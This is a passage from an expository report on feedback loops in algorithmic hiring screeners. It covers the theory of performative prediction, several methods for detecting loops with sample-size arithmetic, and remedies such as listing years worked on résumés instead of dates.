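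Even so, Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can still reward a forecaster for shading her numbers so that the centre picks the option with the more predictable result. They offer two remedies. The first pays her according to how well the decision turns out for the person making it, plus a suitably scaled payment for accuracy. The second pays her according to an estimate of the distance between her forecast and the true chances. In the bookkeepers' example, the second remedy means penalising only the first part of the squared error, the mismatch between score and success rate, so that steering towards less random outcomes earns nothing. However, the stable model would get a perfect mark, so this remedy alone would leave people with gaps at 23.3%.

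### Methods that look for the optimum

If a firm wants the lowest possible error, it has to learn how people react to models it has not yet used. The most direct way is to deploy a slightly different model, see whether the error on the new results rises or falls, and move in the better direction. If the haulage firm raised θ from 0.267 to 0.3, its error would fall from 0.179 to 0.175, so it would keep raising θ until it reached 0.4. A common kind of product test works in much the same way. A firm runs two versions side by side, measures each on the people it scored, and keeps the more accurate one. Where scores affect outcomes, repeated tests like this would widen the gap between the two groups.

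Trial and error is reliable only if the performative risk is bowl-shaped, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that it can be dome-shaped even when retraining converges. In the bookkeepers' formula, it is dome-shaped when *μ* is 0.1 and *ε* is 0.6. Without feedback, 40% of people with gaps would succeed, and under the stable model 25% do. The model with the lowest error is the most extreme one available, which scores people with gaps at 0% and everyone else at 100%, and under it only 10% of people with gaps succeed. In more complicated cases the risk can have several dips, and small steps may lead to one that isn't the lowest.

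Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a more thorough method, by Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues, that searches the whole range of models. It borrows from *bandit* problems, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. A firm learns more from each trial than the gambler does, because after deploying one model it can calculate how any other model would have done on the same data. It remains uncertain only about how the data would change if it deployed the other model. If people can't react very strongly, the firm can rule out many models without trying them.

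The search is still slow. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) reports that getting within a distance *δ* of the optimum this way takes on the order of 1 ÷ *δᵈ* rounds of training, where *d* reflects the complexity of the problem. The number of rounds retraining needs to reach a stable model grows only with the logarithm of 1 ÷ *δ*. For a *δ* of 0.1 and a *d* of 5, the search would take about 100,000 rounds, ignoring constants. Few employers could run that many, and every round would affect real applicants.

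All these methods work with any goal the firm can measure. Hardt and colleagues note that the distinction between learning and steering also applies to goals other than accuracy. If the haulage firm's goal were to increase the number of people with gaps who succeed, trial and error would lower θ instead of raising it.

### Neural networks and stored data

The original theorem excludes most modern models, because a neural network's error isn't convex in its parameters. Mofakhami and colleagues avoid this problem by analysing predictions instead of parameters, since squared error is strongly convex in the prediction whatever model produced it. They show that retraining a neural network converges to a stable model, or to the neighbourhood of one, if the data don't change too much when its predictions change.

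In exchange, they need a stricter limit on how the data may change. Changing the model may make some kinds of record more or less common, but it must not produce a kind that was previously impossible. In their own example, which meets this condition, the model rejects a person with a probability that depends on her score. She then returns, and the features she can change take new values drawn from the original population. The condition would also allow a rejected applicant's gap to grow to a length already common in the data. If a new screener left people with gaps longer than any in the original data, the guarantee would no longer apply.

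Firms also rarely throw away old data. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) prove that the known guarantees for retraining on the latest data alone are the best possible under their assumptions. They also show that training on an equal mix of data from the last two rounds can converge under stronger feedback. The ratio that must stay below 1 for plain retraining can be as high as about 1.15 with this method.

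Mixing in old data affects whether the models settle and how fast, but Khorsandi and colleagues show that it doesn't change which models are stable. It helps when successive models overshoot. The haulage firm's models approach the stable one from one side, so mixing would only slow them down. The third retraining would give a θ of 0.253 instead of 0.2625, and the models would still settle at 0.267.

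Rodemann and colleagues give a reason to keep the first model as well as the first data. If we don't know how people will react to a model, their guarantee on how well it will work beyond its sample is strongest for the model fitted before any feedback. The guarantee weakens with each retraining, exponentially if feedback is strong. They suggest using the first model for the wider population and the later data to estimate how much people will react.

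The guarantees are loose in practice. In German records of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one recorded feature change within 14 days. From this, Rodemann and colleagues calculate that a retrained model's error on the population should exceed its error on the sample by no more than 0.3, with 95% confidence. On their scale, predicting a 50% chance for everyone has an error of 0.69, so an excess of 0.3 would be a serious failure.

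### How well hiring fits the theory

The requirement that data change gradually applies to the data as a whole, so it can hold even when employers turn scores into yes-or-no decisions, as they usually do. If 2,400 applicants have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, raising every score by 0.01 moves only about 24 of them across the threshold. Those applicants get the opposite decision, but the total still changes gradually.

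When many people share the same score or the same value of a decisive feature, a small change in the cutoff can change the result for all of them at once. For example, if a filter rejects employment gaps of more than six months, lowering the limit by a month rejects everyone with a six-month gap. Such a sudden change can leave a retrained system with no stable model or with several.

Thresholds also affect how applicants respond. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) reviews research on people who adapt to algorithms. Some of the models it covers assume that applicants care only about passing, so someone just below the line has a strong reason to change something, while someone far below it has none. According to the review, the decision-maker's error is often not smooth once such reactions are included. The review also distinguishes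 changes that only improve the score, such as leaving months off employment dates, from changes that make a person better at the job, such as taking an accounting course. Many of these models assume that people know the rule. Most job applicants don't, so their reactions are probably weaker and less precise than the models predict.

The basic theory also assumes that people always react to a model as if it were the first one ever deployed, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out. But because of her employment gap, Petra's chances this month depend on the models that rejected her in the spring, even if every employer has since replaced them. Brown and colleagues (2022) extended the theory to cases where the next data depend on the current data as well as on the model, and proved that retraining still converges if both effects are weak enough.

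Delayed effects make a loop harder to notice. Suppose new scores have only half their effect on recruits within a year, because managers change their habits slowly. The haulage firm's scores for people with gaps would then go from 30% to 27.5% to 25.9%, instead of from 30% to 25% to 23.8%, but would still end up at 23.3%. A firm that saw the smaller yearly changes might conclude that its model had nearly settled when most of the harm was still to come. The build-up may have a limit for gaps themselves, since callbacks in Kroft's audit hardly fell after the eighth month of a gap.

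Hiring also involves many employers who retrain at different times on different data. Each sees changes caused by other firms' models, and can't tell them apart from the effects of a recession or a change in the law using only its own records. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list several extensions in which competing or cooperating decision-makers retrain together and converge, provided the models' combined effect on the population is limited enough. No single employer can measure that combined effect.

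The theory fits hiring least well in its account of which results the firm sees. The bookkeepers' example assumes that the firm hires everyone and that the score affects only their training, whereas an employer normally sees results only for the people it hires. The theory can allow for these selective labels by letting D(θ) contain only the people a firm accepts, but the firm can then also lower its error by accepting only people whose results are easy to predict. An applicant with an unusual career may be as likely to succeed as anyone else and still raise the model's average error, because her result is harder to predict. In Krueger's simulated news service, the recommender became more accurate partly because some kinds of reader left. An employer that judged its screener by accuracy among the people it hired could likewise lose unusual applicants while its accuracy figures improved.

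## How can an operator tell that a screener is shaping its own data?

When the haulage firm in the bookkeepers' example reaches the stable model, the model's predictions come true and retraining doesn't change it. The firm's records don't show that managers' reactions to the scores are holding back recruits with employment gaps.

The usual checks of accuracy and calibration don't reveal this feedback. Accuracy can rise whether a model harms or helps people, and retraining restores calibration after feedback has disturbed it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that American and European medicines regulators ask developers to monitor models in use, but that their guidance mostly concerns predictive performance.

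Drift alarms warn when incoming data or a model's errors change, but they can miss feedback loops. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) simulated streams of cases in which predictions made similar cases more common. DDM, an alarm that responds to rising errors, missed every loop, because feedback doesn't always raise the error rate and sometimes lowers it. ADWIN, a different type of alarm, caught all but the weakest loops when the model in use produced feedback, but it can't distinguish a change caused by the model from one caused by a recession. Both kinds of alarm detect only change, so neither can find a loop once the model is stable and the data have stopped changing.

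Low scores are nearly always followed by more low scores, because the same person is being scored twice, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the screener is shaping its own data. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across applicants, but only 4 points among people who had the same score last time. The two scores then have a correlation of about 0.92, which could happen without any feedback. Petra's 0.46 and 0.39 might both reflect her bookkeeping.

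To separate feedback from persistence, an operator needs some variation in scores or decisions that has nothing to do with the applicant.

### Adding noise to the scores

The operator can create that variation by adding a small random number to each score. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, define feedback as the difference between a person's next score and the score she would have had if nobody had ever used the first one. Their test works as follows:

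1. Calculate each person's score as usual and save it.
2. Add random noise, and use the noisy score to make the decision.
3. When the model scores the same person again, save the new score before adding any more noise.
4. Check whether people who drew positive noise the first time now score higher than people who drew negative noise.

The noise is unrelated to anything about the applicant, so it can affect her next score only through what people did with the first one. If each extra point on the first score adds *β* points to the next, the estimate of *β* is the slope of an ordinary regression:

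estimated *β* = covariance of next score and noise ÷ variance of noise.

Its standard error, for *n* people, is

standard deviation of next scores ÷ (standard deviation of noise × √*n*).

If next scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, then with 10,000 people the standard error of the feedback slope is 10 ÷ (2 × 100), or 0.05. A slope of 0.1 would be two standard errors from zero, the usual threshold for a significant result.

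Much of that sample is needed only because people's scores differ in ways the operator could have predicted. Wager and colleagues therefore predict each next score from the earlier score before noise was added, then regress only the remainder on the noise. If this cuts the standard deviation from 10 points to 4, the operator needs 1,600 people instead of 10,000 for the same precision. But a true effect two standard errors from zero has only about an even chance of reaching significance. For an 80% chance, the operator would need about 3,100 people with the adjustment and 20,000 without it.

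The test's main advantage is that the operator doesn't need to know how the feedback occurs. It would detect the effects of a longer employment gap, a discouraged applicant or a manager's changed behaviour, as long as they affected the next score. The operator can't tell from the test which of them was responsible.

Wager and colleagues tried the method on a classifier that a search engine was about to connect more closely to its other predictive systems. They took about 100,000 records from its logs, fitted the classifier on half, and used a set of rules to add artificial feedback to the other half over five simulated periods. One rule raised a feature at random if it was already high and the previous prediction was positive. The noise added to the scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 on the log-odds scale, which moves a score of 50% by about 2.5 percentage points. The method recovered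 the general shape of the feedback, including a jump where predictions turned positive, even though the rules broke its assumption that feedback simply adds to the next score. The pilot shows that the method can find feedback of a realistic size. Because that feedback was artificial, the pilot doesn't show whether the search engine had any of its own.

Hiring would be harder, because an employer usually reacts only to whether a score passes a threshold. Noise would have to add at least 4 points to raise Petra's score from 0.46 to 0.50, and with a standard deviation of 2 that happens to about one person in 44. Suppose a rejection lowers the next score by 5 points and first scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Only one applicant in a hundred falls in any one-point range near the threshold, so the average slope is 0.05. Even after adjusting for earlier scores, the operator would need 6,400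 people for that slope to be two standard errors from zero.

The test also compares one person with another, so it misses effects that everyone shares. If Petra's rejection leaves a case out of the training data, the retrained model may score all bookkeepers with gaps a little lower, whatever noise they drew. Finding no effect therefore doesn't rule out a loop through selective labels.

### Randomising the prediction itself

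Gower-Winter and Krempl propose a more drastic method, for use while an organisation is still collecting its first outcomes and before anyone has built a model. The organisation assigns each person a good or bad prediction at random, lets people act on it, and compares the two groups' success rates with a chi-squared test, a standard test for a difference between proportions. The haulage firm, for example, would give managers made-up forecasts about new recruits.

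If *a* and *b* are the success rates after good and bad predictions, their formula for the number of people needed in each group is

*N* = 3.841 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] ÷ [2(*a* − *b*)²],

where 3.841 is the value the test must exceed for significance at the 5% level. Halving the difference between the groups roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

The formula sets the typical result exactly at the borderline, so an experiment of this size would miss a real effect about half the time. The last column of the table instead uses the standard calculation for an 80% chance of detection. The 7% and 4% rates match the callback rates in Kroft's audit after one month and eight months out of work, and the 1% and 0.7% rates are close to the offer rates per application in the Swiss diaries. The other two rows are for examples later in this section.

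| Success rates to tell apart | People per group, from the formula | People per group, for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 68% and 60% | 280 | 560 |
| 30% and 23.3% | 340 | 690 |
| 7% and 4% | 444 | 900 |
| 1% and 0.7% | 7,200 | 14,700 |

Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term *region of indistinguishability* for effects too small to detect with the number of people available. A drop in the offer rate from 1% to 0.7% is well inside that region for a firm that can randomise 1,000 applicants, even though it eliminates nearly a third of offers.

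The researchers found no dataset built to study the problem, so they used records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site that had shown some recommended items in random positions on the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a statistically significant effect on clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect for men was so small that tests on samples of 100,000 detected it only 52% of the time. Clicks on clothes are very different from job performance, but the result shows that reliably detecting a weak effect can require more than 100,000 cases.

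The simple comparison assumes that predictions push everyone's outcome in broadly the same direction. If a bad forecast discourages half the recruits and spurs the other half to prove it wrong, the averages may match. A difference between the groups therefore shows that predictions affect outcomes, but finding none doesn't rule out an effect. The method also needs reliably recorded outcomes, so a firm that judges bookkeepers after a year will wait at least that long for its answer.

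### Hold-out groups

Once a screener is in use, the operator can set aside a *hold-out group*, people chosen at random whose treatment does not depend on their score. The haulage firm could keep scoring every recruit but hide the scores of a random group from their managers. Under the stable model, 23.3% of recruits with gaps would succeed where managers saw the scores, and 30% would succeed in the hold-out group if managers there treated everyone alike. The firm would need about 340 recruits with gaps in each group for a 50% chance of detecting that difference, and about 690 in each for an 80% chance.

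Managers who see some recruits' scores may start to guess the others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a *cluster-randomised trial*, which gives randomly chosen care-givers access to the model and compares patient outcomes between care-givers with and without it. The haulage firm could likewise randomise whole branches. This takes a larger sample than randomising individual recruits, because people in the same branch tend to have similar results. With 50 recruits per branch and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the firm would need about 3.5 times as many recruits (1 + 49 × 0.05). Comparing results before and after the model arrived would be easier, but anything else that changed in the meantime could explain the difference.

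A hold-out group can also supply clean data for retraining. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors prescribe aspirin to women with high scores, which prevents some cases, so a model refitted on all the records would underestimate these women's risk, as with the hospital alerts in Toronto. Women in the hold-out group get no score and doctors follow ordinary good practice, so their records show the risk without the score's influence.

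The operator has to create this group deliberately. People who had a score but got no treatment are no substitute, because someone had a reason not to treat them. Similarly, applicants who got an interview despite a low score are a poor guide to other low-scoring applicants, because a recruiter may have known something in their favour.

A larger hold-out group makes the next model more accurate but leaves more people without the benefit of the current one. Suppose a firm has 10,000 people, holding out each person causes a loss of 1 unit, and errors in a model trained on *n* people cause a loss of 100 ÷ *n* units for each of the others. The total loss is 10,000 units if the firm holds out 100 people, almost all from the model's errors, and 5,100 units if it holds out 5,000, almost all from the holding out. The loss is smallest, at 1,900 units, when the firm holds out 1,000 people.

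Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that with well-chosen hold-out groups, the total cost over a population of *N* people need not grow faster than *N*^(2/3). If the population is eight times as large, the total cost rises about fourfold, compared with eightfold for a method that leaves a lasting error in everyone's scores. The proof assumes that the true risks drift gradually and that a more accurate score leads to better treatment.

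Their theory only partly fits hiring because it assumes that the score helps the person being scored. A patient in the hold-out group may miss a useful warning, whereas an applicant may be better off if nobody uses her score. In hiring, the employer bears much of the burden of a hold-out group. Sarah Bana, a co-author of the pymetrics study, recommends something like a hold-out group in an interview with the trade publication HR Dive. She advises employers to let a random subset of applicants through the first stage, see how they fare, and repeat this regularly, because jobs change faster than the algorithms do.

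### Switching the rule on and off

When decisions affect who turns up to be judged, the operator can change its predictions on a set schedule and check whether the mix of cases changes with them. Gower-Winter and colleagues call their version *checkerboard* detection. The operator divides the values of a feature into bands and gives neighbouring bands opposite predictions, whatever the true answers are. After a fixed number of cases, called the trial length, the operator swaps the predictions. It then tests whether each kind of case became more or less common during the trials depending on the prediction it received.

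A hiring firm could test for this by inviting applicants with short employment gaps and rejecting those with long ones for 1,000 applications, doing the reverse for the next 1,000, and continuing to alternate. If people with long gaps apply increasingly often during the rounds that favour them and less often during the others, the firm's decisions are changing who applies, because an outside cause such as a recession wouldn't start and stop on the firm's schedule.

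The method assumes that people respond within a single trial and that outside changes take longer than one trial. Longer trials caught more loops in the simulations, but detection got worse when sudden outside changes happened more often than the predictions were swapped. The method also raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs with no feedback, although Gower-Winter and colleagues had set the significance threshold at 1%. It failed completely on credit-card data in which only 0.17% of cases were fraudulent, so it may also fail for jobs where very few applicants succeed.

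Each run used 100,000 cases, and detection fell noticeably once a real model with feedback of its own handled even a quarter of them. Few employers have that many applicants or could use a checkerboard to decide most of their cases. The method also deliberately gives people wrong predictions, as Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge. It is more plausible for choosing which advertisements to show than whom to interview.

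### Correcting for what people did with the score

An operator that can't randomise scores may still know how people acted on them. *Causal monitoring* uses this information to estimate how accurate a model would have been if its predictions had not changed anyone's treatment.

Suppose a job centre's model predicts that 100 people will stay unemployed, and the centre gives 80 of them, chosen at random, a training course. Of those 80, 40 stay unemployed, as do 14 of the 20 who get no course, so the model appears to have been right about 54 people. The inverse propensity weighting that Li and colleagues used counts each person without the course as five. By that estimate, the model would have been right about 14 × 5, or 70, people if nobody had taken the course, so the course made the model look less accurate than it was.

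In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) apply this weighting to a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors may respond to a high score by booking a follow-up appointment. The team compares three warning signs that a hospital could monitor: a fall in how often the model's predictions are right overall, the same fall within particular groups of patients, and predicted risks that are too extreme for any group. For each, the hospital can randomise the appointments or rely on doctors' ordinary decisions.

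| What the hospital watches | If it randomises appointments | If doctors decide |
|---|---|---|
| How often predictions are right, overall or by group | Every patient must have some chance of each option | The same, and the records must include everything relevant to both the doctor's choice and the outcome |
| Whether predicted risks are too extreme | No further assumption | The records must include everything relevant to both the doctor's choice and the outcome |

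As doctors come to trust the model, it becomes harder to meet the requirement that everyone has some chance of each option. If every patient with a high score gets an appointment, nobody can observe what would have happened to those patients without one. An automatic hiring threshold creates the same problem from the first day.

In simulations where the model's accuracy suddenly fell, unadjusted monitoring was the fastest method to detect the fall when it affected all patients, but among the slowest in some other cases. Watching for predicted risks that were too extreme was consistently the most powerful of the adjusted methods. Randomisation sped up detection when the fall affected patients with appointments, but slowed it when the fall affected those without, because it left fewer patients in that group.

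Causal monitoring is narrower than the noise test. It checks whether the model still works once feedback is set aside, but doesn't measure how strong the feedback is. To measure the feedback, an operator has to compare outcomes under the different treatments, such as the 70% and 50% unemployment rates at the job centre.

### Learning from old scores

Another approach treats the score as a possible cause of the outcome. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, train a second model to predict outcomes from a person's features and the score they received. If the second model works, an operator can estimate how an applicant would have done with a different score, and can test a planned screener before using it on anyone.

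Feedback is hard to detect because a screener normally gives the same score to everyone with the same features. In the bookkeepers' example, the chance of success is ½ + *μx* + *ε*θ*x*. Under the stable model, θ is 0.267 and success rates differ from one half by 0.267. These rates fit a trait effect *μ* of 0.2 with a feedback effect *ε* of 0.25, but they fit equally well if *μ* is 0.267 and there is no feedback. An operator could not distinguish the two explanations with any amount of data from this model. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this problem arises in general when scores follow a fixed rule and nothing more is known.

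They identify three situations in which the effects can be separated:

- The scores contain some randomness, so that similar people get different ones.
- The scoring rule is more complicated than the real relationship between features and outcomes. If success rises in a straight line with experience but scores follow a curve, any matching curve in the outcomes must come from the scores.
- Predictions fall into categories, such as "recommend" and "do not recommend", so they jump where people's features change only gradually.

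The last two depend on assumptions about the shape of the real relationship. If success actually follows a curve, an operator using the second model may mistake that curve for feedback. When Mendler-Dünner and colleagues simulated feedback on American census data, including the score improved predictions about a new screener in all three situations, but made them worse when none held. They recommend using the method to judge small changes to a screener rather than a very different one.

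The method also assumes that scores affect only people's outcomes, not their features. It could therefore detect managers who neglect low-scoring recruits, but it isn't designed for a loop in which low scores lengthen applicants' employment gaps. It also requires the operator to have saved every score at the time of the decision, because rerunning an old model may not reproduce the scores, for instance if an applicant's file has changed.

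### Thresholds and lenient reviewers

Thresholds sometimes create a usable experiment by accident. The wholesaler interviews people who score 0.51 and rejects people who score 0.49, although the two groups are almost alike. In a *regression discontinuity* design, researchers fit the trend in later outcomes on each side of the threshold and measure the jump between them. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains the central assumption, that chance decides which side of the threshold these people fall on. This fails if applicants can retake a test until they pass or recruiters can raise a favourite's score above the threshold. The textbook gives the example of Chilean class sizes, where irregularities rule out the design.

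Recruiters often treat a score only as advice. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes research that handles such a recommendation as an encouragement. The effect of an interview is then

jump in later outcomes ÷ jump in the share interviewed.

Suppose 80% of people just above the line get an interview and 10% of those just below it do. If the share in work six months later is 5.6 percentage points higher just above the line than just below it, the estimated effect of an interview is 5.6 ÷ 0.7, or 8 percentage points. This assumes that crossing the line affects later work only through the interview.

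By the formula in the previous table, an even chance of detecting a jump of 5.6 points from about 61% requires roughly 570 people on each side of the threshold, and more once the researchers also estimate the trends. A position with 2,400 applicants and evenly spread scores has 48 people within 0.02 of the threshold on each side, so the wholesaler would need at least twelve positions of that size. The result would apply to people like Petra, who narrowly missed, but not to someone with a score of 0.10.

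When people apply more than once, summarising each person by her highest score can also mislead a researcher, even though it correctly shows whether she ever passed. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) studies this choice in a model of hospital alerts where each patient has two scores and an alert follows if either reaches the threshold. An alert after the first score changes the patient's care, which can change the second score.

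In one of Hait's examples, alerts cut the rate of bad outcomes by 4 percentage points, but a comparison based on each patient's highest score shows a rise of 1 point. Early alerts lower half of the later scores, which brings sicker patients into the group just above the threshold. They raise the other half, which moves healthier patients out of that group. Equal numbers enter and leave, so a common check for a sudden change in the number of people at the threshold doesn't detect the problem. More data or a narrower comparison doesn't help either. Using each patient's first score gives the right answer, provided early and late alerts are equally effective. For job applicants, the equivalent would be to compare people by their first score from a vendor, before any of its clients could have affected later scores.

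Li and colleagues checked their algorithms using another natural experiment, the random assignment of applicants to lenient and strict recruiters. Researchers can compare how all the applicants assigned to each kind of recruiter fare later. They have to assume that a recruiter affects an applicant's future only by granting or refusing the interview, and that a lenient recruiter would pass anyone a strict one would.

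The design is weak when few applicants pass under either kind of recruiter. Suppose strict recruiters pass 4% of applicants and lenient ones pass 6%. If an interview raises the chance of being in work six months later by 8 percentage points, the two groups' employment rates will differ by only 0.16 percentage points. Even a 50% chance of detecting that difference would require around 720,000 applicants per group.

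### When the effect appears at another firm

Most of these methods come from settings where one organisation can see what happens after its decisions. A hospital can follow its patients through their stay, and a search engine scores the same pages every day. But when the wholesaler rejects Petra, the lower score appears at the haulage firm. The wholesaler sees a later score only if she applies there again, and rejected applicants who reapply are a misleading sample.

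Suppose the wholesaler interviews 1,000 applicants at random and rejects another 1,000 at random. Half of each group are able bookkeepers. The wholesaler makes offers to 30% of the able interviewees and 10% of the others, and all of them accept. This removes 150 able people and 50 others from the interviewed group, so 44% of those still looking are able, compared with 50% of the rejected group. If everyone still looking applies elsewhere, those rejected without an interview will look better on average. A researcher comparing the two groups' later scores could wrongly conclude that rejection had improved them.

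Researchers can avoid this by following all 2,000 people, whether or not they apply again, and measuring an outcome that everyone has, such as being in work six months later. If 60% of the rejected group find work by then, and interviewed applicants who get no offer do so at the same rate, the rate for the whole interviewed group is 20% + 0.8 × 60%, or 68%. With about 280 people per group, researchers would have a 50% chance of detecting the difference.

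That result would show that a rejection prolongs unemployment. To establish a loop, researchers also have to show that the extra time out of work lowered applicants' later scores. The 8 points in this example come entirely from the lost chance of a job, and would be the same if every other employer ignored gaps in employment.

Public employment records could show how much longer rejected applicants stayed unemployed, including those who never apply to the same firm or vendor again.

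A vendor with many clients could supply the second part by rerunning its own models. If the haulage firm's supplier rescored Petra's application, changing only the gap from six months to two, the difference between the scores would be the model's penalty for the extra four months. The vendor can run this comparison on every application it holds, so the result doesn't depend on who applies again.

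Combining the two sources would give a rough measure of the loop:

extra months out of work per rejection × points lost per month.

The product is valid only if the extra months fall where the model penalises them, so researchers would need to calculate it separately for short and long gaps. It would also leave out people who stop applying because they expect to fail, and the Swiss analysis suggests they are important.

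Linked records still wouldn't account for displacement. If the number of interviews is fixed, inviting Petra means turning somebody else away, and a comparison of invited and rejected applicants would count her gain without subtracting the other person's loss. The comparison would correctly measure how a rejection affects one applicant, but it would overstate how much total unemployment would fall if employers rejected fewer people. To measure that fall, researchers would have to randomise whole local job markets, which no single employer or vendor could do.

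### Random rejection and random acceptance

Measuring the harm of rejection seems to require rejecting people at random, which is hard to defend because it denies interviews to applicants who would otherwise have had them, usually without their knowledge. If the loop exists, the harm also grows after the experiment ends, at firms that took no part in it.

Random acceptance avoids most of these problems and measures the more important effect, that of rejection on the people the screener rejects. The wholesaler could interview a random few of the applicants below its threshold and compare them with the rest, whom it would have rejected anyway. If the firm adds interview places for them, nobody else loses one. Random rejection would add only a measure of the effect on people the screener favours, who are less likely to be caught in a loop.

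If the firm can't add interviews, it can hold a lottery only among applicants the model scores almost the same, just above and below the threshold. This limits the harm to the people displaced. Someone at 0.51 may lose a place to someone at 0.49, but her claim to it was hardly stronger. Unlike a regression discontinuity, the lottery doesn't depend on assumptions about trends or on applicants being unable to influence their exact scores.

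Fybish and Susnjak point out that hold-out groups raise an ethical problem when collecting data means that patients miss a treatment the model recommends. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that holding no one out can be worse, because the errors then spread to everyone's scores. Their argument is strongest where operators will keep updating the model regardless, and weaker where they could stop using it.

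Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that it may be inappropriate to use a model at all when the effects of its predictions are subtle and experiments are too costly or unethical, unless some method can detect those effects without intervention. Employers are rarely in that position, because a few extra interviews are a small burden compared with withholding a treatment. Lenders have less freedom to experiment, since, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note, regulation prevents them from assigning interest rates at random to see who defaults.

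## What can break the loop?

An employer can try to weaken a loop without first measuring it. The haulage firm could stop asking Petra when she last worked, or keep the question and give less weight to the answer. A law could also require the firm or its software supplier to look for the problem. The table lists remedies that change what a screener learns about applicants or how it chooses among them. An employer could combine any of them with exploration, which provides outcomes for applicants who would otherwise have been rejected.

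| Remedy | What it interrupts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Listing years worked instead of dates | The next employer's view of the gap | One large field experiment |
| Giving less weight to a gap | The penalty for months that earlier rejections caused | Proposal only |
| Letting stored test results expire sooner | One bad session counting at many employers | Proposal only |
| Using different models at different employers | The same people failing everywhere | Theory and simulation |
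| Drawing lots among applicants with close scores | The same people always falling just short | Ethical argument, no hiring trial |

### Years instead of dates

*Reducing discrimination against job seekers with and without employment gaps* (Kristal, Nicks and colleagues, 2022) reports the field experiment, a British résumé audit. Between October 2019 and March 2020, researchers applied to 9,022 vacancies for eight jobs, from warehouse operative to software engineer. They sent each employer one application from "Sarah Smith", a mother with nine years' experience in two jobs, and randomly chose one of four versions of her work history. A positive reply meant an interview, an offer or another sign of progress, such as repeated missed calls.

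| Work history on the résumé | Positive replies |
|---|---|
| Dates, with the last job ending 2.5 years ago | 32.9% |
| The same dates, plus a note that she left to look after her children | 32.8% |
| Dates, with the last job continuing | 35.0% |
| Number of years in each job, no dates | 37.7% |

Résumés that listed the number of years worked in each job, instead of dates, received about 15% more positive replies than résumés with a gap, and about 8% more than those of people still in work. Explaining the gap made no difference, although the British government was advising people to do it.

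Hiding the gap can't account for most of this gain. The gap set Sarah Smith back only about 2 percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.146), whereas listing years gained her nearly 5. Someone with no gap to hide would have gained almost 3 points from the new format, though this figure is less certain. Kristal and colleagues found it significant (p = 0.038), but Nicks, Hardy and colleagues analysed the same trial with slightly different adjustments in *Facilitating return to the labour market with a novel CV format intervention* (2021) and got p = 0.051, or 0.102 after allowing for the number of comparisons. The new format's advantage over résumés with a gap is secure in both analyses.

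The trial may also understate the gap penalty because it compared applicants with gaps to applicants who had a job. Sarah Smith was moving from Nottingham, and Nicks and colleagues suggest that employers may have doubted whether someone with a job there would come. In Kroft's American audit, employed applicants also did worse than people who had just lost a job, so a newly unemployed applicant would have been a better comparison.

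Kristal and colleagues then ran three online experiments to find out why the format helps. In a pilot, 250 people with hiring experience thought the applicant had more experience when the résumé listed years of experience instead of dates, but they didn't find that résumé easier to read or more novel. In the next experiment, 761 people rated a man or a woman with ten years' experience for a job in software or human resources. They were about 2 points more willing, on a 100-point scale, to advance the applicant if the résumé listed years. Afterwards, those who had seen dates remembered the applicant having 8.4 years' experience on average, while those who had seen years remembered 9.4. A third experiment, with 1,521 people, found similar gains of just over 2 points for applicants with five years' experience and with fifteen. Some of these results became borderline when the researchers included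 participants who had failed attention checks.

None of the résumés in the online experiments had a gap, so the experiments tested how the format affects readers' judgment of experience, not whether hiding time out of work helps. A program that adds up months from dates counts every month, so it may not give the extra credit that human readers gave. Hiding a gap could still help against software, because a filter for six-month gaps needs dates to detect them.

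### Forms that require dates

An applicant can't leave out her dates if the application form requires them. Nicks and colleagues excluded vacancies with such forms from their trial. They put the share at 1% in one part of their report and around 5% in another, so few vacancies on the British site they used in 2019 required dates. But software can most easily calculate a gap for these vacancies, and the trial didn't test them. Nicks and colleagues urge job platforms to stop requiring dates. Jamie Gloor, one of Kristal's co-authors, suggests in the University of St.Gallen's *Don't mind the (career) gap?* (2022) that employers' systems ask for total years instead.

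Asking every applicant for years worked instead of dates would also keep missing dates from becoming a sign of a gap. Suppose the format is optional and 200 of 1,000 applicants have long gaps. If all 200 leave out their dates and only 100 of the others do, two-thirds of the undated résumés belong to people with gaps, compared with a fifth of all résumés. Employers could then reject undated résumés. Kristal and colleagues expect wide adoption to make hiring fairer, but they tested the format when few other applicants were using it. They also note that an interviewer can still ask for the dates, though by then the applicant would at least have reached the interview, which she didn't in the earlier loop.

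### When hiding a fact shifts suspicion to a group

An employer who can't see a fact may guess it from something else. The best-known case is "ban the box", a set of American laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 applications from invented young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after the laws took effect. Employers who asked about records were 63% more likely to call back an applicant without one. At these employers, white applicants got 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws took effect and 43% more afterward.

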